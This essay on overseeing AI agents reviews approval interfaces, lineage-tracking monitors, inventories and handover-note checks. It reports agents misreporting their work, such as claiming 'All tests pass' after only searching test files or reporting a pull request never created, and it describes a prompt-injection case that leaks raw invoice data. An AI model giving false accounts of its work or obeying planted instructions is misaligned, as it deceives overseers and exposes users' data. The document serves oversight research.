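*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, reports the most detailed test of how to present an agent's actions. It starts from an invented case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one of the documents cause the agent to fill `report.csv` with the invoices' raw rows. The agent then requests approval to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has allowed the agent to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient. It breaks the user's instruction only because of where the file's contents came from.

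The researchers' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps track of this *lineage*:

1. A recorder saves every tool call with its actual inputs and effects. It doesn't use the agent's description of its own work.
2. A tracker links files and permissions in a graph. The links show which file came from which, where the agent copied it and who gained access to it.
3. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. If file *z′* draws on inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, its lineage includes all of theirs: *L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*).
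4. Before an action with outside consequences, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's original instruction.

The monitor then returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the record is complete and the effect breaks the instruction, and "allowed" otherwise. Because it checks for completeness first, it doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign that an action is safe.

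The inheritance rule is deliberately cautious. A file of totals is also derived from the raw rows, so judging files by their sources alone would rule out the file the user asked for. The monitor therefore has to consider both what the agent read and how it made the file.

The ledger shows the person approving the action the original instruction, quoted, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows a plain description of the consequence, in this case that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the events on which that description is based. In the study, the screen did not show the monitor's verdict, so people had to judge for themselves.

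Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Two of the interfaces, the full log and the ledger, contained the same facts.

| | Plain prompt | Exact inputs added | Full log in time order | Ledger with linked consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
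| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Organising it by consequence, as the ledger did, may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and people approved seven of 30 with each.

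The fall in legitimate approvals matters more than it seems to in the table, because most real requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, and people behave as they did in the study. With plain prompts, they would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 82 good ones, compared with two or three and about 140 with the ledger. The ledger would prevent three more unsafe approvals, but people would refuse 58 more good requests and take twice as long over each decision. That could be worthwhile for payroll data but not for meeting invitations. People would probably also become less suspicious if unsafe requests were that rare.

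The tasks involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing, so the results may not apply to infrastructure. In principle, the method would suit change 3 well, because the graph already records who has gained access to what. An approval screen could show the engineer that the command would let the reporting job overwrite payroll files.

The researchers also tested the monitor without people. It identified 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven, and it raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. When it blocked everything it classed as a violation or unknown, one agent carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 attacks instead of 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104, but only 92 when the monitor had incomplete records. Incomplete records are normal on a real laptop, where an install script can change a file that isn't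 named in any tool call.

### Clearer displays can increase false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In the last study, each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps and screenshots. For the other four, they used a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence.

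People who spotted an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. The paper's averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven, though the size of that rise is very uncertain with so few answers.

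The likely cause is that the marks came from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, so people were reading the agent's claim in a more official-looking form. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found much the same in programming. Its 36 participants were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

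People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the Cumulative Consent Ledger than with the plain log. The two displays differ in many ways, including that the ledger takes its facts from a recorder instead of the agent. It therefore seems sensible to take the facts in any display from the system itself, and to measure confidence as well as accuracy when testing the display.

### An inventory and a baseline

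An inventory lists what exists, including servers, packages, permissions, credentials and tool connections. As with a bill of materials, a program should build it by querying the running systems (here the cloud provider, the laptop and the harness) rather than reading the project's files.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) shows that the list of packages a project declares can differ greatly from what it loads when it runs. Vangala and Malik had three coding agents write projects for 50 tasks in four languages, 1,000 runs in all, and compared the two sets of packages. In JavaScript, about 49% of the declared packages never loaded, and about 62% of the loaded packages weren't declared. The projects still worked because other packages bring in some of the undeclared ones automatically. But an engineer who searched the declarations for a vulnerable package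 would overlook most of what was running. One run also doesn't load everything a program might need, so a package that didn't load isn't necessarily safe to delete.

The inventory should also cover the agent's own set-up. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a signed list of an agent's tools, approvals, credentials, memory and the data it can reach, which a company can compare between versions. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a repository shows which skills are available but not which ones an agent used in a particular run, so the skills used have to be listed from run records. These proposals cover what to collect, and a supervisor could still find the result unreadable.

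Comparing the inventory with a *baseline*, an earlier inventory that someone has checked and accepted, produces a list of changes short enough to read. The engineer's laptop may hold 2,000 packages, but only a handful will be new since Monday. The comparison also shows the rented server, even though no infrastructure file lists it.

Comparing an environment with its baseline won't reveal mistakes in the baseline itself. The first baseline therefore needs a thorough review, which could take days for an old cloud account. After that, the baseline should change only when a person accepts a difference. Otherwise the company will approve errors automatically, as the drift tool did when it copied the wildcard into the infrastructure files.

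TaskVM's three columns are a good way to show the comparison. For change 3, they would look like this:

| Wanted | Must stay the same | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the job can read the new sales folder | the job has no access to payroll | the job can read and write all 60 folders |

The middle column makes the problem obvious, but only if someone has thought of payroll beforehand. The only evidence for this layout is the study of 37 people, who did tasks in ordinary applications.

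### Grouping changes by consequence

Lists of changes are usually sorted by time or size, but both are poor guides to importance. Installing a package can alter thousands of files harmlessly, while a single asterisk in an access rule can expose an entire data store. A better order starts with changes that expose data or could destroy it, then lists those that affect what later agents do, those that cost money, and the rest.

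A program can sort most changes with fixed rules, such as "any new write permission goes at the top". Changes the rules don't recognise should also go near the top. Each entry can also carry one of TaskVM's labels for actions: reversible, compensatable (deleting the server makes up for renting it) or irreversible.

The ledger study is the best support for this practice, but its main result was uncertain. The ledger failed with chains of steps, which matters for change 1 because a summary containing only "startup file changed" leaves out what will happen to `node` the next morning. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

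### Owners and expiry dates

If every resource has a named owner and an expiry date, someone can say what it is for, and nobody has to remember to look for it. The program that creates the resource attaches both as labels, and a second program notifies the owner shortly before the expiry date. If nobody renews the resource, the second program switches it off, waits a week for complaints and then deletes it.

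Labels that people fill in by hand are unreliable. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg et al., 2026) studied one organisation that didn't use the standard owner labels. The system it tested searched tickets, code history, cloud logs and staff directories. When the search led to a deployment program, the system traced it back to the commit or ticket behind it and then to a person, rather than naming the program as the owner. The system found at least one person with a verified connection for 99 of 100 resources, while an ordinary coding agent did so for 89.

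The result shows that an organisation can often identify a resource's owner after its creation, for about 63 cents per resource, although recording the owner at the start is simpler. However, language models did most of the verification, and the researchers work for a security company, Sola Security. Being connected to a resource also doesn't make someone responsible for it. For example, someone who fixed a database last year may have no authority to delete it.

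Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* offers a milder version of expiry. Based on the last 30 days of use, it recommends that customers review or delete projects with little activity. For busy projects whose owners are all inactive, it recommends a new owner. Low activity is a crude sign of abandonment, since a yearly tax job would look unused for most of the year.

Deleting a resource can also create a problem if something still refers to it. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) followed cloud resources for three years and found that attackers take over names that companies have given up but still link to. The attackers preferred resources whose names anyone can choose and claim, and avoided those where the provider assigns an address at random. An expired storage area with a chosen name is therefore riskier than an expired server with a randomly assigned address, and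 the clean-up program has to remove the links before it releases the name. For anything that holds data, the expiry date should trigger a review, never an automatic deletion. None of these studies tests whether expiry dates reduce the number of forgotten resources.

### Handover notes and trial rebuilds

A handover note is the agent's account of what it leaves behind. It can include things that no scan will find, such as why the job needs a certain folder, but its factual claims need checking. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only an agent's final report, the model could reconstruct about a fifth of the actions in the log. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" in its report when it had only searched the test files. In another, the agent reported a new pull request that it had never created.

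One study recommends linking each claimed result to the action that verified it. For an agent-built environment, it is better to query the environment directly. If the agent writes "I removed the test server" in its note, a program can query the cloud provider to see whether the server exists, then mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or unchecked. Using another model to judge the claims is less reliable. In the same study, a model that compared claims with the logs judged 67% of a sample to be supported, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. Checking the note can't reveal what the agent left out, so the supervisor still needs the inventory.

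A trial rebuild uses the same idea as routine rebuilding, but takes place before the agent hands over its work. A separate program starts with an empty machine or cloud account, builds everything from the files alone, and checks whether the job runs.

Agent-built projects often fail the first time they are rebuilt in a clean environment. When Vangala and Malik moved each agent's projects into clean containers, the share that ran on the first attempt ranged from 18% for Claude Code's Java projects to 96% for its JavaScript projects. Nearly all the projects worked after the agents saw the errors and made repairs, usually within three rounds. A rebuild is therefore an easy way to find missing pieces while the agent is still available to fix them.

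The rebuild has to run the actual job. Matter cites a test in which 90% of projects passed a check that only read the code for missing packages, but only 38% passed when the packages had to load. Even a successful rebuild won't reveal anything the job doesn't need. For example, the report would run on a clean machine with the wildcard permission in place, so the rebuild should use the narrowest permission the company intends to keep.

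### The five changes on one page

These practices could produce the following page for the reporting example. Its details are invented. A program writes everything except the agent's quoted claims.

This summary compares the environment after Tuesday's repair of the sales report with Monday's accepted baseline. It covers the cloud account in all regions, the laptop's files and the harness settings. Users inside the sales database were not checked, nor was whether anyone has already used the job's wider access.

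| Consequence | Before and now | What it can reach | What depends on it | Owner and next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Data exposed** (change 3) | The job could read one folder. It can now read and write all 60. | payroll and every other folder in the store | tonight's report needs to read one folder | Engineer: narrow the permission before tonight's run |
| **Later agents gain access** (change 2) | A new tool connection starts in every session on this laptop. Its version isn't fixed. | the sales database | nothing in the reporting job | Engineer: remove, or approve a fixed version |
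| **Continuing cost, copied data** (change 4) | One new server, disk and public address, absent from the infrastructure files | the disk holds a month of sales files | nothing, since the test is over | Engineer: expires Friday; delete the disk too |
| **Different software from tomorrow** (change 1) | The PDF tool's installer edited the startup file, so new terminals will use another `node`. | every JavaScript program on the laptop | the PDF tool | Engineer: remove the line, then test the tool |
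| **Requested work** (change 5) | 12 changed lines in one pull request | the report's code | the nightly report | Reporting team: review and merge |

| Claim in the agent's note | Result of the check |
| --- | --- |
| "The report works again" | confirmed by a trial rebuild that could read only the new folder |
| "The job can access the new folder" | confirmed, but it can also overwrite 59 others |
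| "I removed temporary resources" | contradicted: the server is still running |

The page ends with the patch, which was all the engineer originally saw. The engineer has to decide on the permission before tonight but can leave the server until Friday. The page also contains the answers to all four questions from the start of this section, though no one has measured whether engineers would answer them correctly after reading a page like this.

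The page has some obvious weaknesses. The database connection's next release could add new instructions, so the second row can go out of date without any change on the laptop. An agent that made 200 lasting changes would need a longer page or a summary that leaves some out, and the summary could omit a serious mistake. The "not checked" line is as important as the table, because without it a reader could easily assume the page covers everything.

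### Is the summary one more thing to trust?

Hossain and colleagues raise this objection to their own system: "a consequence summary is a new point of trust." If the scanner doesn't check a region, the engineer will be wrong about that region and more confident than before. Results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show that this worry is plausible.

The objection is correct, but the engineer already relies on a summary, the agent's closing message. A scanner is easier to test than a language model's description of its own work, because it does the same thing each time and someone can compare its output with the system. The company has to run the scanner from an account the agent can't change, and each row of the output should include the command that produced it so the engineer can repeat the check.

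The company can also test the whole arrangement by planting mistakes. Once a month, a colleague opens a harmless port or adds a spare user account without telling the engineer. If the page doesn't show the change, the scanner needs fixing. If the page shows it and the engineer doesn't react, the page is badly designed or nobody is reading it. Hossain and colleagues call for a related experiment that would give people deliberately wrong summaries and measure how often they notice. Until someone runs it, companies have little basis for letting a summary replace direct checks on the few things that matter most, such as who can delete the backups.

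### Does legibility cost capability?

An agent that has to declare and label every resource, and keep its changes few enough to explain, will sometimes perform worse than one without these requirements. It may need more steps, or have to reject a good solution because nobody could follow it. For example, an agent might find a set of 400 network rules that makes a service 10% faster than the 12 rules an engineer would write. The engineer could check the 12 rules in a few minutes but might never fully understand the 400.

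With the ledger's monitor, one agent finished four fewer of 120 harmless tasks when the ledger's records were complete, and 12 fewer when they weren't. TaskVM followed users' instructions more faithfully than ordinary agents in an automated benchmark but used more computing. Better tools might reduce both the lost tasks and the extra computing, and the monitor's results suggest that restrictions interfere less with harmless work when records are good.

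A company can avoid much of the conflict by restricting what an agent may leave behind rather than how it works. In a disposable environment with copied or invented data, the agent can work in any way. Only the files come out, and they have to pass a trial rebuild before anyone applies them to the real system. The agent in the reporting example could have worked this way and lost little more than the time it took to write down the server and the permission.

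This doesn't work for faults that appear only in production, or in an emergency, when waiting for a rebuild could prolong an outage. In these cases, the company has to let the agent act directly and accept a period in which nobody fully knows the system's state. It can limit that period by setting the agent's access to expire and requiring a new inventory the same day.

Whether a company accepts the 400 rules should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. It could reasonably accept them on an internal test network that it rebuilds every week. For the payroll database, it should choose the 12 rules, even though the service would be slower.
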